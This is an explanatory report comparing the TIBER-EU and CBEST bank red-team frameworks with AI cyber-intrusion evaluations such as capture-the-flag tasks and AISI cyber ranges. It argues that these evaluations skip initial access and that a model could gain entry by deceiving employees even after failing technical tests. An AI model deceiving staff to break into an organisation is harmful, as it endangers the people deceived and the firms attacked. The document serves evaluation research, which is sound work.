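# Full-scope human red-team frameworks as templates for AI intrusion evaluations

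## What is a full-scope red-team test, and how does it differ from the tests given to AI systems?

A full-scope red-team test is an authorised simulated attack on a whole organisation. The testers, usually an outside firm, target its people, procedures and technology, and also try to enter its premises where the rules permit. Most staff do not know about the test, because it is partly meant to show whether they would notice a real attacker. Large banks and other important financial firms undergo such tests on their live systems, under TIBER-EU in Europe and CBEST in Britain. TIBER-EU is a common European framework from the European Central Bank (ECB), while CBEST has been used by the Bank of England and its fellow UK regulators since 2014.

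AI developers and government institutes also run hacking tests, with an AI system as the attacker. Before anyone decides how to release a model, they want to know how much damage it could do or help a criminal do. These tests mostly take place inside a puzzle or a simulated network, normally with nobody to deceive and no building to enter.

### Four kinds of security test

A vulnerability scan only looks for known weaknesses in machines and software. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), scans are automated, though a person sometimes checks the results for false alarms. Because a scan does not measure anyone's alertness, there is little reason to keep it secret.

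An ordinary penetration test exploits the weaknesses it finds to see how far an attacker could get. The *Cyber Lexicon* (2023) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, defines it as an attempt to defeat the security features of an information system, typically under specific constraints. Such a test often covers one system in isolation, so it is good at finding technical faults but, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), inadequate for judging how a whole organisation would withstand a targeted attack. The organisation's security teams also typically know that the test is under way, according to the consultancy IOActive (2026). This limits what the test can show about detection and response.

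The boundary between full-scope red-team tests and ordinary penetration tests is a little blurred. The *Penetration Testing* page from the IEEE, an engineers' association, lists social engineering among the disciplines penetration testers draw on. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, information or approval, so some ordinary penetration tests may involve staff as well as machines.

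A full-scope red-team test targets the organisation itself. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team exercise* as one in which testers simulate an adversary trying to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. If the process is settling payments, for example, any person, procedure or machine that offers a way to compromise it could be in scope. How far the testers may go, and with whom, depends on the rules of engagement, the written list of what they may and may not do.

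A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a red-team test on an organisation's live systems, with scenarios based on intelligence about the attackers likely to target it. A red-team exercise can also use scenarios the testers invent, so it helps to distinguish the two terms, although the FSB treats them as synonyms. TIBER-EU requires an outside intelligence firm to study the organisation and its likely attackers before the testers finish their plan. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some financial firms to undergo TLPTs, and a TIBER-EU test can meet that requirement.

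Full-scope red-team tests differ from ordinary penetration tests in secrecy as much as in scope. Inside the organisation, only a small control team knows about a TIBER-EU test. This team manages the risks and can halt the test at any time. The ECB defines the blue team as all other staff, from receptionists to network analysts, plus the organisation's outside service providers. CBEST has the same arrangement and calls the staff who know about the test the control group. In the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators tell firms to keep that group as small as possible and to report any suspected leak immediately.

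### In, through and out

TIBER-EU testers schedule their work in three phases, which the ECB calls "in", "through" and "out". They get into the organisation's systems, move through them, and then carry out the agreed action and withdraw. The ECB also gives a more detailed six-step method as an example. Its first four steps (research on the target, preparation, launch and break-in) fall roughly within "in".

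Suppose an outside attacker wants to reach a bank's payment system. The attacker first needs a foothold, which might come from a flaw in a public website, an employee who believes a false message, or an office where a visitor could get near the equipment. Security specialists call this stage initial access, the term MITRE uses in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks. MITRE's list for this stage includes software exploits, physically added hardware, and phishing, which is social engineering by electronic message.

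After gaining a foothold on an office computer, the attacker still has to move from one system to another, gathering permissions on the way, to reach the payment system. An employee may be involved again here, perhaps because they have access that the attacker lacks. At the payment system, the attacker does what they came to do and leaves. If the bank requires staff to approve large transfers, the attacker still has to get past an employee at this point. People can therefore matter in all three phases, while the building matters mostly in the first.

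Testers do not always get through a phase in the time they have, since they cannot prepare for months or break the law as real attackers may. When testers are stuck, the control team may give them a leg-up, which is help such as network access, so that the test can go on to the later phases. The control team records what it gave, and the testers' report has to list the leg-ups and the routes that failed. A reader can then see that the testers could not get in without help, even if they eventually reached the payment system.

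### What AI systems face instead

One common format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a contained hacking puzzle of a kind also used in human competitions. The solver has to find a flag, usually a random string of characters, somewhere in the target system. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that the format appeals to evaluators at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) because a program can grade an answer just by comparing two strings. He also noted a drawback: the result is only a yes or a no, so a model that nearly solved the task scores the same as one that got nowhere.

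Bank testers use the word "flag" differently. In a TLPT, it means an agreed objective, such as access to a named system. Under TIBER-EU, the control team should set at least one flag for each system in scope. People have to review the record of the attack to decide whether the testers reached a flag and, if they did, what that means. The ECB says explicitly that the test as a whole has no pass or fail.

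A cyber range is closer to a bank's network. AISI uses the term for a controlled network that simulates real systems, in which an AI agent works on its own over many steps towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. One range AISI uses to test models simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. However, the ranges have lacked active defenders, and AISI explained in 2026 that the attack begins at initial network access. In TIBER-EU's terms, the model receives a leg-up before it starts, so the result doesn't cover most of the "in" phase.

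More fundamentally, a bank test assesses the defender, whereas an AI evaluation keeps the target fixed and assesses the attacker. The bank test produces an account of the organisation's strengths and weaknesses. It depends on competent testers, which is why the ECB sets strict requirements for hiring them. Anyone who borrows from the bank regimes has to allow for this difference, because a leg-up that helps a bank learn more from a limited test can hide the ability that AI evaluators want to measure.

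AI tests can also be repeated more often than full-scope red-team tests. TIBER-EU tests normally take place three years apart, and the ECB describes them as snapshots. AISI made 122 runs with seven models in a single comparison of two ranges. Evaluators can reset a simulated network after every run, which lets them measure how often a model succeeds. Full-scope tests are harder to repeat under the same conditions because employees may remember the last attempt.

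Ghanem called "red teaming" an ambiguous and overloaded term. His team prefers "task based probing" for sessions in which an expert works on a hard hacking task with a model to see what it takes to solve it, and no one attacks an organisation.

### How a test result becomes a claim about safety

Developers can use the results of these tests in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk from a system is acceptable. The simplest version is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will probably rest on such arguments, and that later ones will need other grounds as models cross dangerous capability thresholds.

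*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down into risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators can hardly test this on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, here two sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. They set the thresholds by estimating, ideally from experiments, how people at different skill levels would score. The claim holds if the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

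This argument holds only if the tasks are good stand-ins for the real activity and the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds another premise. Before anyone designs a proxy task, a "red team" (here the people who think up ways of causing harm) lists the strategies that a user or the model might pursue, and it has to be competitive with them at finding such strategies. If the list omits a strategy, no proxy task is designed for it, and failure on the other tasks provides very little evidence about that strategy.

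### A model that fails the test and gets in anyway

A purely technical evaluation can miss deception in this way. A model that fails every CTF task in both sets cannot break into the bank's website, but it might still be able to write to an employee, keep up a false identity over several messages and gain access to the network. The CTF score would not reflect this ability, because the test has no human target, real or simulated, for the model to deceive. An evaluator may conclude from the score that the model is poor at technical exploitation, but not that it cannot get into a bank.

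Goemans and colleagues acknowledge deception, naming spear phishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person or organisation) as one method a risk model might cover. A developer who followed their template in full could create proxy tasks for it, but their worked example covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They also advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a model that cannot enable the basic scenarios is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That is sensible if the evaluators know which route is easiest. For a system trained largely on human language, persuading a clerk could well be easier than exploiting a server, and CTF tasks alone cannot show whether it is.

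The omission matters for capable models too. In 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both AISI cyber ranges, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Those are strong results for what happens after entry, but the test did not cover how the model would get in. When an earlier version had completed only one of the ranges, AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained". In 2025 an audience member asked Ghanem about attacks that get users to give up their credentials. He answered that the ranges assumed initial access because attackers have many ways of getting it, and that his team did not evaluate the use of employees once inside the network either.

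To close the gap, evaluators would have to include people, and perhaps premises, in the test. The bank regimes are an obvious place to look for rules on doing so safely. Whether those rules carry over depends on four things: what they let testers do to staff and buildings, how many of the known routes into an organisation involve either, what AI systems have managed when they tried to deceive someone, and what an evaluation with human targets would have to settle in advance. Published rules, test designs and results are enough to answer these questions without describing lures, pretexts or entry techniques.

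## How do TIBER-EU and CBEST run a test from start to finish?

The ECB published TIBER-EU in May 2018, four years after CBEST came into use, and revised it in January 2025. National authorities that choose to adopt TIBER-EU publish their own versions, such as TIBER-DE or TIBER-NL. TIBER-EU and CBEST tests follow the same basic sequence. The firm and its regulator first agree on what matters most, then an outside company works out who would plausibly attack the firm, testers carry out the attack, and the firm repairs what failed.

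### Which texts bind and which guide

The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. Firms selected under it must undergo a TLPT at least every three years, although the authority can change the interval. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, published in June 2025, sets out the detailed rules. The *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which the ECB published in November 2025, explains how the large banks under ECB supervision should carry out their tests.

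Only DORA and the Delegated Regulation are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU. According to the ECB, the law sets out what a test has to achieve, and TIBER-EU explains how to do it. The texts overlap heavily because the EU's legislators told the drafters of the regulation to follow TIBER-EU. But TIBER-EU also has mandatory requirements, and a firm that ignores them can lose recognition for its test.

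The regulation covers, among others, systemically important banks, central securities depositories (which record who owns which securities) and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt any of these firms if its importance or risk profile does not justify a test, and it can add other firms. A large bank may volunteer for an extra TIBER test, but it does not count towards the bank's DORA schedule.

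CBEST relies on supervision rather than a dedicated law. The Bank of England calls it a guiding framework, not a detailed prescriptive methodology. Regulators ask a firm to take part during the normal supervisory cycle or after an incident, and a firm can also propose a test.

### Who does what, and why the roles are separate

The tested firm is responsible for its own TIBER-EU test from beginning to end. Its control team sets the scope, hires the outside companies and manages the risks, and the team's lead handles the daily decisions. The team needs people near the top of the firm's escalation chain for security incidents. If the defenders notice the testers, they will report an attack, and someone who knows about the test has to intercept that report before the firm calls the police or warns other banks.

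The authority appoints a test manager, with at least one alternate, to check that the firm follows the rules. The test manager approves the main documents but does not run the test and is not accountable for its results. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to choose people who are not currently supervising the firm, partly so that the firm treats the test as a chance to learn.

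Under TIBER-EU, the test manager can refuse to recognise the test. The ECB lists foul play, a provider that repeatedly fails to do its job, and a loss of secrecy among the possible reasons. The test manager should first warn the control team's lead so the firm can correct the problem if possible. A firm that loses recognition may continue the test for its own benefit. For a large bank under DORA, the ECB can also end the test and require the bank to repeat it.

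The firm's control team has the power to halt the test because a mistake on live systems could crash a service or expose customers' data. The texts differ on how freely the team may use this power. The ECB's framework lets the control team order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it fears damage to a system. The ECB's guide for large banks requires the test manager's agreement for a pause. The European Commission's regulation lets the team's lead suspend the test in exceptional circumstances and does not require prior approval. Because the regulation takes precedence, a lead who saw a payment system failing could presumably stop the test first and discuss it afterwards.

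The firm needs the power to stop the test because it knows its systems best and would suffer most from an accident. But it also has an interest in looking secure, and could use that power to end an attack that was going badly for it. Doing so is less attractive when an outside official can withhold recognition of the test.

The outside intelligence firm, which the ECB calls the threat intelligence provider, also has a role separate from the testers'. Both teams may belong to the same company, but then the intelligence staff cannot report to the testers' side. This presumably makes it harder for testers to choose the attackers they find easiest to imitate.

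TIBER-EU allows a firm to use its own employees as testers in exceptional cases, with the test manager's approval. The ECB is wary of this, since employees already know what the firm can detect. Under DORA, firms that use internal testers must use external ones for every third test, and a mixed team counts as internal. The largest banks must use external testers every time.

The regulation also requires an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The testers must supply five references from earlier assignments. An intelligence provider needs at least a manager with five years' experience, one colleague with two, and three references. If a firm can show that no such provider is available, it may hire a less qualified one if it takes and records measures against the added risk.

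The blue team does not learn about the test until the attack is over. The European Commission explains that security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

### Preparation: up to six months

A TIBER-EU test formally begins when the authority sends the firm a written notification. The ECB advises authorities to contact the firm well before then, because hiring providers and agreeing on a scope can take a long time.

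Within three months, the firm must send the test manager a project plan, the name of the control team's lead, the communication channels it will use, and a code name. Everyone should then refer to the firm by its code name where possible, because the test documents will describe its weaknesses in detail. Once the authority accepts these papers, the firm sets up the full control team, and the authority checks its membership.

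Within six months of the notification, the firm must also submit a scope document approved by its management body. The document lists the firm's critical or important functions, meaning those whose disruption would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. For each function, the firm names the systems behind it and says whether an outside supplier runs them. The firm must also explain why it included or left out each function. The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions.

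The control team then sets the flags. For a payment system, one flag might be the ability to alter a payment instruction, which would compromise data integrity, and another might be the ability to read customers' records, which would compromise confidentiality. The scope limits what the testers are trying to reach, but they may use any part of the firm's computer infrastructure as a way in. Depending on the scenarios that follow, a function can be in scope and not be attacked.

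Meanwhile, the firm hires its intelligence provider and testers. Before signing contracts, the control team has to show the authority that the provider and testers meet the requirements, and it cannot go ahead if the authority disagrees. The control team also assesses the risks of testing on live systems and consults the test manager. The ECB wants the firm to have backups and a way to restore the systems before testing starts.

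### Intelligence, scenarios and the test plan

The intelligence provider usually has four to six weeks to research the firm and the groups that might attack it. It looks for information an attacker could use, such as leaked passwords, vulnerable software or details that employees have posted online, and studies the groups' motives and usual methods. Some authorities publish a general report on threats to their financial sector, which gives the provider a starting point.

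The firm helps with this research. It can supply an overview of each system in scope, its own threat assessment and examples of recent attacks. The ECB's justification is that much of what a real attacker would learn about an internal network is hard to obtain legitimately.

From this material, the provider proposes a range of scenarios and recommends some of them. The test manager comments, the testers say which ones they could carry out, and the control team's lead selects at least three. Each scenario must run from the first attempt to get in to the final action on the target. At least one must threaten the availability of a service, at least one the integrity of data, and at least one the confidentiality of information. A single scenario can threaten more than one of these.

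One of the chosen scenarios, which the ECB calls "scenario-X", may depart from the intelligence so that the firm can test a method that nobody has yet used against it but that may appear in future. Because only one scenario may do this, most of the test stays tied to known attackers.

The test manager must approve the intelligence report before the testers can complete their plan, which typically takes another two or three weeks. For each scenario, the plan names the attacker to imitate, the flags, the expected route and the time for each phase. It also lists permitted and forbidden techniques and the ethical limits on social engineering. The testers should prepare alternatives in case a route fails. The control team and the authority must both approve the plan and any later changes.

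### At least 12 weeks of attack

Active testing must last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the scope requires it. The Commission based this minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, reasoning that testers need enough time to go through every phase of an attack. Testers can run the scenarios one after another or at the same time.

If an obstacle blocks the planned route, the ECB wants the testers to improvise as a capable attacker would. The testers report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week, and the ECB strongly recommends daily contact, especially at critical moments. They log all their actions, partly so that the defenders can later compare the log with their own records.

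If an employee discovers the testers, the test can still continue. The control team proposes a way to do this without revealing more than necessary, and the test manager has to approve it. If the testers find a serious vulnerability, the firm may repair it during the test, in consultation with the test manager.

If the test cannot otherwise continue, the authority may allow limited purple teaming, in which the testers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together for the rest of a scenario. In one version, "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers and then let them resume. This time counts towards the 12-week minimum, so the secret attack may last less than 12 weeks. The firm must record any such exercise, and the conditions under which it took place, in its test summary.

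### How leg-ups work

The European Commission divides leg-ups into information, such as a description of an internal system, and access, such as an account or a connection to the office network. The ECB also mentions devices.

Testers may need this help because they have less time than real attackers and must respect legal and ethical limits, or because the firm has defended itself well. The ECB allows a leg-up in either case, so readers cannot tell from a leg-up alone whether the defences were good or the schedule was short.

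Suppose a bank's 12-week test allows four weeks for getting into the network, and every attempt fails. If the testers spent the remaining eight weeks still trying to get in, the bank would have strong evidence about its outer defences but none about whether anyone would notice an intruder approaching the payment system. If the control team instead gives the testers an ordinary employee's account, they can also test the later phases. The bank learns more this way, although it doesn't find out whether the testers would eventually have got in without help.

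The control team starts planning leg-ups when it selects the scenarios. The testers advise on what they might need, and their plan lists each possible leg-up with a deadline. If the testers are still stuck at the deadline, the control team should provide the help promptly. This takes some preparation, because a new account or an unusual device could alert the blue team. The testers may also ask for help that is not in the plan, but both the control team and the test manager must approve it.

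The ECB says that a leg-up from the firm should not give the testers direct access to a flag or switch off a security control. Unlike an account on the office network, an account with full control of the payment system could make the rest of the scenario pointless. The regulation also allows a leg-up only when the testers have no other reasonable way to continue.

A firm may also give its providers background information at the start, separately from any leg-ups. The ECB calls this a "grey box" test, and calls a test in which the testers start with no such information a "black box" test. It reports that firms generally gain more from a test when they share more. The information should be something that an advanced attacker, with more time and fewer scruples than the testers, could have found.

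CBEST has the same procedure, which the Bank of England also calls "de-chaining" because it breaks the chain between one stage of the attack and the next. The test plan sets out the criteria for requesting help and the expected timing. The regulator has to agree to the help, and the testers note it in their report.

CBEST scenarios can also start inside the firm by design. In a malicious insider scenario, the testers play an employee who already has legitimate access, and they agree with the control group on the type of account and its privileges. This initial access is part of the simulated attack rather than help given after the testers fail to break in.

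### From the last attack to the attestation

The control team, the providers and the test manager agree when active testing ends. The control team's lead tells the blue team about the test only after that. The testers have four weeks to deliver their report, which includes the flags they reached and missed and the vulnerabilities they found.

The defenders write their own report. For each step in the attack, they record what they detected and which log entries support this, and they explain why they think the successful attacks worked. The report is due within ten weeks of the end of active testing, so if the testers use their full four weeks, the defenders have about six left.

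The two teams must also meet within those ten weeks to replay the attack step by step, comparing what the testers did with what the defenders saw. The testers can explain what else they might have achieved with more time. A further purple-team exercise then covers questions the test left open, for example by discussing a different scenario or by trying on live systems an attack that the testers could not complete. The ECB recommends holding both sessions once the defenders' report is largely finished, which makes the schedule rather tight.

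The testers also have to clean up, ideally after the joint exercises. They remove any malicious software and backdoors, delete the passwords they obtained and tell the firm which accounts they compromised.

The test manager checks that the red and blue team reports contain the required information and notifies the firm. The firm then has eight weeks to submit a summary of the test and a remediation plan. For each shortcoming, the plan must give the underlying cause, the proposed fix, its priority, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. All participants also give each other feedback on how the test went, though this is optional for the test manager.

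Finally, the authority issues an attestation, a signed document confirming that the test met the requirements. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on it, so a bank that operates in several of them does not need to repeat the test for each one.

A firm that used all the time available for preparation and closure, but only the minimum for active testing, would need roughly 62 to 65 weeks to complete the process, plus the time the test manager needed to check the reports. The attack would take only about a fifth of that.

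### Why nobody passes or fails

An attestation records the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any of those functions that were not tested, the length of the active phase, whether the bank used internal testers and which documents the authority examined. It does not certify that the bank is secure, and the regulation does not require it to include how many flags the testers reached. A bank could therefore receive an attestation even if the testers reached every flag. The authority could also refuse one to a bank that stopped every attack, because somebody had warned its security staff about the test.

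The ECB says the test has no pass or fail mark because its purpose is to help a firm improve. There are also practical reasons to avoid a mark. Three scenarios cannot cover every plausible attack, and the testers, the flags and the amount of help the testers get differ between banks. If testers capture four flags at one bank after two leg-ups, and one flag at another bank without any, the first bank has not obviously done worse.

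A mark would also encourage firms to make the test easier. The Bank of England already asks providers to report any firm that leaves vulnerable systems out of scope, tells its security staff about the test, alters the final reports or presses the provider for a favourable result. Firms have some reason to do these things now because regulators read the results, and they would have more if a failure went on record.

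A poor result can still have consequences, even though the test is not marked. For the banks it supervises, the ECB describes the test as both a learning experience and a supervisory tool. Each bank's supervisors assess the results and the remediation plan, then follow them up as part of their ordinary work. In Britain, regulators use the results to form a view of the firm's security and may track its remediation for a year or longer.

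### How CBEST compares

The Bank of England and the ECB divide up the work slightly differently, as the table shows.

| | TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The tested firm, with oversight and approvals from the authority's test manager | The regulator, while the firm's control group organises the work |
| Phases | Preparation; testing (intelligence, then attack); closure | Initiation; threat intelligence; penetration testing; closure |
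| Time | Up to 6 months for preparation, at least 12 weeks of active testing, and 18 weeks or more for closure | About 6, 10, 14 and 4 weeks for the four phases; 9 to 12 months on average |
| Accreditation of testers | Minimum experience, references and certificates; accreditation where feasible | Bank of England accreditation and membership of CREST, a cyber security industry body |
| Live systems | Required | Required unless there are legal or ethical restraints |
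| Main outputs | Intelligence report, test plan, red and blue team reports, summary, remediation plan, attestation | Targeting and intelligence reports, test plan, penetration test report, two capability assessments, remediation plan |
| Result | No pass or fail | No pass or fail |

The difference in leadership is clearest when the parties set the scope. In CBEST, the regulator identifies the important business services to test, and the control group then proposes the systems that support them. Under TIBER-EU, the firm makes the first selection and the authority approves it. Otherwise the difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because a CBEST control group also hires the providers, manages the risks and can order a temporary halt.

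CBEST is stricter than TIBER-EU about who may do the testing. The Bank of England accredits each provider, and the provider must employ people who have passed CREST's exams in managing and carrying out simulated attacks. These people sign off the major activities and reports. CREST also handles complaints and investigates attempts by providers to manipulate a test. TIBER-EU leaves more of this checking to the tested firm and its test manager.

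TIBER-EU and CBEST also examine the defenders' performance differently. Under TIBER-EU, the blue team writes its own account and replays the attack with the testers. In CBEST, the testers assess how well the firm detected and responded to them, using set indicators and interviews with its security staff. The intelligence provider separately scores the firm's own threat intelligence work. The firm supplies evidence for both assessments but cannot vet the results before the regulator receives them. CBEST scores parts of the exercise but gives no overall mark.

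After a round of tests, the UK regulators combine the findings into an anonymised report for the whole sector, so that firms that did not take part can also learn from them. A firm can combine CBEST with a foreign regulator's similar test if both authorities agree and the combined test still meets CBEST's minimum criteria.

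## What may human testers do to staff and buildings?

TIBER-EU testers may deceive a bank's employees, and may try to enter its premises if the country and the bank allow it. CBEST testers may deceive employees too, but physical attacks can fall outside the test. Both frameworks specify deadlines and documents much more precisely than how testers may treat people, so each test's plan and contracts set most of the limits.

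### Deceiving employees

The ECB lists activities that a TIBER-EU test may use to imitate a real attack, subject to the law. They include tricking people by email, by telephone and in person, and sending people into the firm "under various guises" to gather intelligence. The providers may also collect public information about employees, suppliers and customers, as well as employees' account and password data. An outside supplier's staff can also be targets, because a test usually covers the people who perform outsourced functions.

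In the preamble to its regulation, the European Commission describes testers who compromise a firm's servers and networks and "exploit its staff through social engineering", and it wants them to use such methods as appropriate. Deception is therefore a normal tool in a TLPT, though how much each test involves depends on its scenarios.

An authority that adopts TIBER-EU should first check that the framework does not conflict with national or European law. Each tested firm should then get a legal analysis of its own test. The ECB expects the contract and the firm's full consent to remove many of the legal concerns, though not necessarily all. A bank that runs one test across several countries must also respect each country's legal limits, since a ruse that is lawful at head office could be unlawful at a foreign branch.

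The test plan must set out the ethical limits and explain how the testers will protect the privacy of the people involved. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) does not specify what the limits should be. A plan could put certain employees or personal subjects off limits, but the idea has to come from the testers, the control team or the test manager, none of whom has the job of representing the employees.

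The ECB is more specific about contracts, which should prohibit testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees, and from destroying equipment or disclosing results without authorisation. The same prohibitions apply when a firm uses its own staff as testers. Roughly, a tester may deceive employees but may not threaten or bribe them into helping. It is less clear whether testers may use pressure that falls short of a threat, so the test plan matters most in those cases.

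The EU also regulates who may do this work. *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, reproduces the relevant article of the EU regulation. External red teams must have knowledge and skills in social engineering and physical penetration, as well as professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The insurance may help to pay for harm, but the requirement doesn't specify what counts as misconduct towards an employee.

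### Entering premises

TIBER-EU scenarios may include attempts to breach a firm's physical security to reach its network or leave a device there. The ECB requires appropriate safeguards, such as the firm's formal consent, and requires testers to stay within the law. Where relevant, the intelligence provider's report also covers ways of getting into the premises.

Whether testers may use physical methods depends first on the country. The ECB's annex of requirements has an entry for jurisdictions that allow physical red teaming, "provided all necessary precautions are taken". Under its guidance on test plans, national versions may include physical methods "in some cases". Because the ECB says that scenarios "may" include these methods, not that they "must", a TIBER-EU test need not involve anyone approaching a building, though the testers still need the skill.

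National guides have differed on physical testing. *The Big TIBER Encyclopedia* (2024), by NVISO, a security company that carries out these tests, compared the guides of 16 countries. Five of them (Austria, Germany, Luxembourg, Portugal and Romania) mentioned physical testing. Another six described a scenario-X, the one scenario in a test that may depart from the threat intelligence. The remaining five, including Spain and Sweden, mentioned neither.

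NVISO reports that around 85% of its TIBER exercises included a physical component as part of a scenario-X. The figure comes from a single provider, which does not give the number of tests behind it, and it predates the 2025 revision of TIBER-EU. Still, it suggests that physical tests are not banned simply because a guide does not mention them. NVISO adds that the authorities would welcome a physical scenario in such cases if it helped the firm.

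According to NVISO, banks often want to see a physical attack even when there is too little intelligence to justify one, and scenario-X lets them include it. The 85% therefore reflects banks' curiosity about physical attacks, not how often criminals try to walk into their offices.

In CBEST, the Bank of England is more cautious about physical attacks. Its guide lists them, along with attacks that flood a service with traffic, as examples of scenarios that may fall outside the scope of the penetration test. The guide does not define "physical attacks", which could mean sabotage as well as entry, and "may" allows exceptions. A reader therefore cannot assume that a CBEST test included or excluded the building.

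Testers may also drop CBEST scenarios for ethical or legal reasons. If a scenario would end in damage, the control group can let the testers continue until they are able to cause it, then make them stop. The Bank of England admits that this has less impact than a full test, and suggests that firms explore the excluded scenarios separately. At the final review, the testers should mention those scenarios again so the firm does not forget them.

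MFSA rates CBEST as strongly aligned with TIBER-EU, but this does not resolve the difference over buildings. MFSA compared the regimes' procedures, roles and documents to help firms judge testers' previous experience, and two regimes can be nearly the same in these respects but have different rules on physical entry.

### The firm consents, but the employee does not know

A bank's management agrees to the test, but the employees whom the testers deceive do not know about it, because a warning would put them on their guard. There are narrow exceptions. The European Commission accepts that a firm may tell someone outside the control team if it has cogent reasons and the test managers agree, for instance to keep the test secret after a defender has noticed it. For CBEST's insider scenarios, the Bank of England recommends that firms consider involving staff and using real user profiles and devices.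 An employee who helps set up such a scenario presumably knows about it, but is not the person being deceived.

The firm's consent is clearest for things it owns. CBEST testers must have permission to test the systems in scope to avoid breaching the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against unauthorised access to computers. It is less clear what an employer can agree to on behalf of an employee as a private person. For example, the intelligence provider may study employees' social media posts, which remain personal whatever contract the employer signs.

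Staff get some protection after the attack. The Bank of England requires firms to remove staff names and email addresses from the penetration test report before sending it to the regulator. This keeps the regulator's files from identifying employees who made mistakes. But the rule applies to the regulator's copy, so the employer may still find out who believed a false message.

TIBER-EU does not clearly guarantee an explanation to everyone who was deceived. The ECB wants the control team to inform the blue team once active testing ends, but elsewhere it mentions informing the blue team's "key members", and only the relevant members join the replay of the attack. An analyst who missed an alert will probably be invited to the replay, but a receptionist who let a tester in might hear about the test only through colleagues.

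### Two designs for deceiving employees with less harm

Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) proposed two methods for running tests in which someone tries to obtain a physical asset, such as a laptop, partly by deceiving staff (*Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*). They were concerned that a badly run test could upset employees, invade their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation, and that lawsuits or lost productivity might follow.

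Dimkov and colleagues set five requirements for a test. It should be realistic, so that employees behave as they would on a normal day. It should be respectful, with testers treating employees ethically and not damaging the trust between them. It should be reliable, in the sense that it does not make employees less productive. It should also be repeatable, giving the same result if nothing in the environment has changed, and reportable, with a log of all actions and findings that the organisation can use.

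Realism conflicts with respect for staff, because the surest way to get normal behaviour is to tell people nothing. The two designs balance these aims differently, mainly in what happens to the custodian, the person in charge of the asset.

In the environment-focused design, the custodian knows about the test and the testers do not deceive them. The test measures the security of the custodian's surroundings, including the other employees. An organisation could use it to check whether a stranger can reach the chief executive's office without testing the chief executive. In the custodian-focused design, the custodian does not know about the test and is also being tested. Dimkov and colleagues consider this version more realistic but less respectful.

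In a series of tests of both designs over two years, students tried to obtain laptops at a university. The tests are decent evidence that both designs are workable, but weaker evidence about banks, because a university is open to visitors and losing a laptop matters much less than losing control of a payment system.

TIBER-EU is closer to the custodian-focused design, because everyone outside the control team is supposed to be unaware of the test. In the environment-focused design, a tester can sometimes avoid deceiving the person nearest the target and still learn something about everyone else. Either kind of test is hard to repeat, because employees may remember an earlier one.

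### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, at night. They worked for Coalfire, a company the state's Judicial Branch had hired to test the security of its courts. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the two men showed them a letter of authorisation, and the deputies contacted state officials, who confirmed that the job was real.

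The county sheriff had DeMercurio and Wynn arrested anyway. He argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state could not authorise anyone to break into it. They spent the night in jail and faced charges of burglary and possession of burglary tools.

The client's support was also weaker than the letter suggested. The Judicial Branch confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but said it had not intended the work to include forced entry into a building. Coalfire believed that the written agreement covered what its employees had done. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to settle for $600,000.

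The settlement came more than six years after the arrests, so authorisation did not protect the testers when they needed it. Their letter showed that they had permission, but the sheriff disputed whether the body that gave it had the power to do so. The client and the testers also disagreed about what the permission covered, which a more precise agreement could have prevented.

A bank could run into the same problem if it rents a floor in a shared building. The ECB gives the tested firm's formal consent as an example of a safeguard for physical methods, but the landlord may control the lobby and employ the guards. For computer systems, the ECB recommends that firms ensure their contracts with suppliers allow testing on the suppliers' infrastructure. Firms would seem to need a similar agreement for premises they don't own.

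A TIBER-EU control team can intercept an alarm that travels up the bank's own reporting chain, but it cannot intercept a call to the police from a neighbour who sees someone entering the building at night.

### What criminals can do that testers cannot

Even in a full-scope test, testers are not allowed to do everything a criminal might. A criminal can bribe a clerk, threaten a manager or damage a system, and doesn't need a landlord's or supplier's permission.

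An insider scenario can make up for part of this difference by giving the testers the access that a bribed employee would have. The testers can then find out how far such an employee could get, but not whether any employee would accept a bribe.

This makes a failed attack harder to interpret than a successful one. If testers deceive an employee and reach a flag without a leg-up or background information, a criminal with similar skills could probably do the same. If every employee sees through the testers' ruses, the bank has some evidence that its staff can resist those ruses, but none about how they would respond to bribery or threats.

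### What the 2025 CBEST tests found about people

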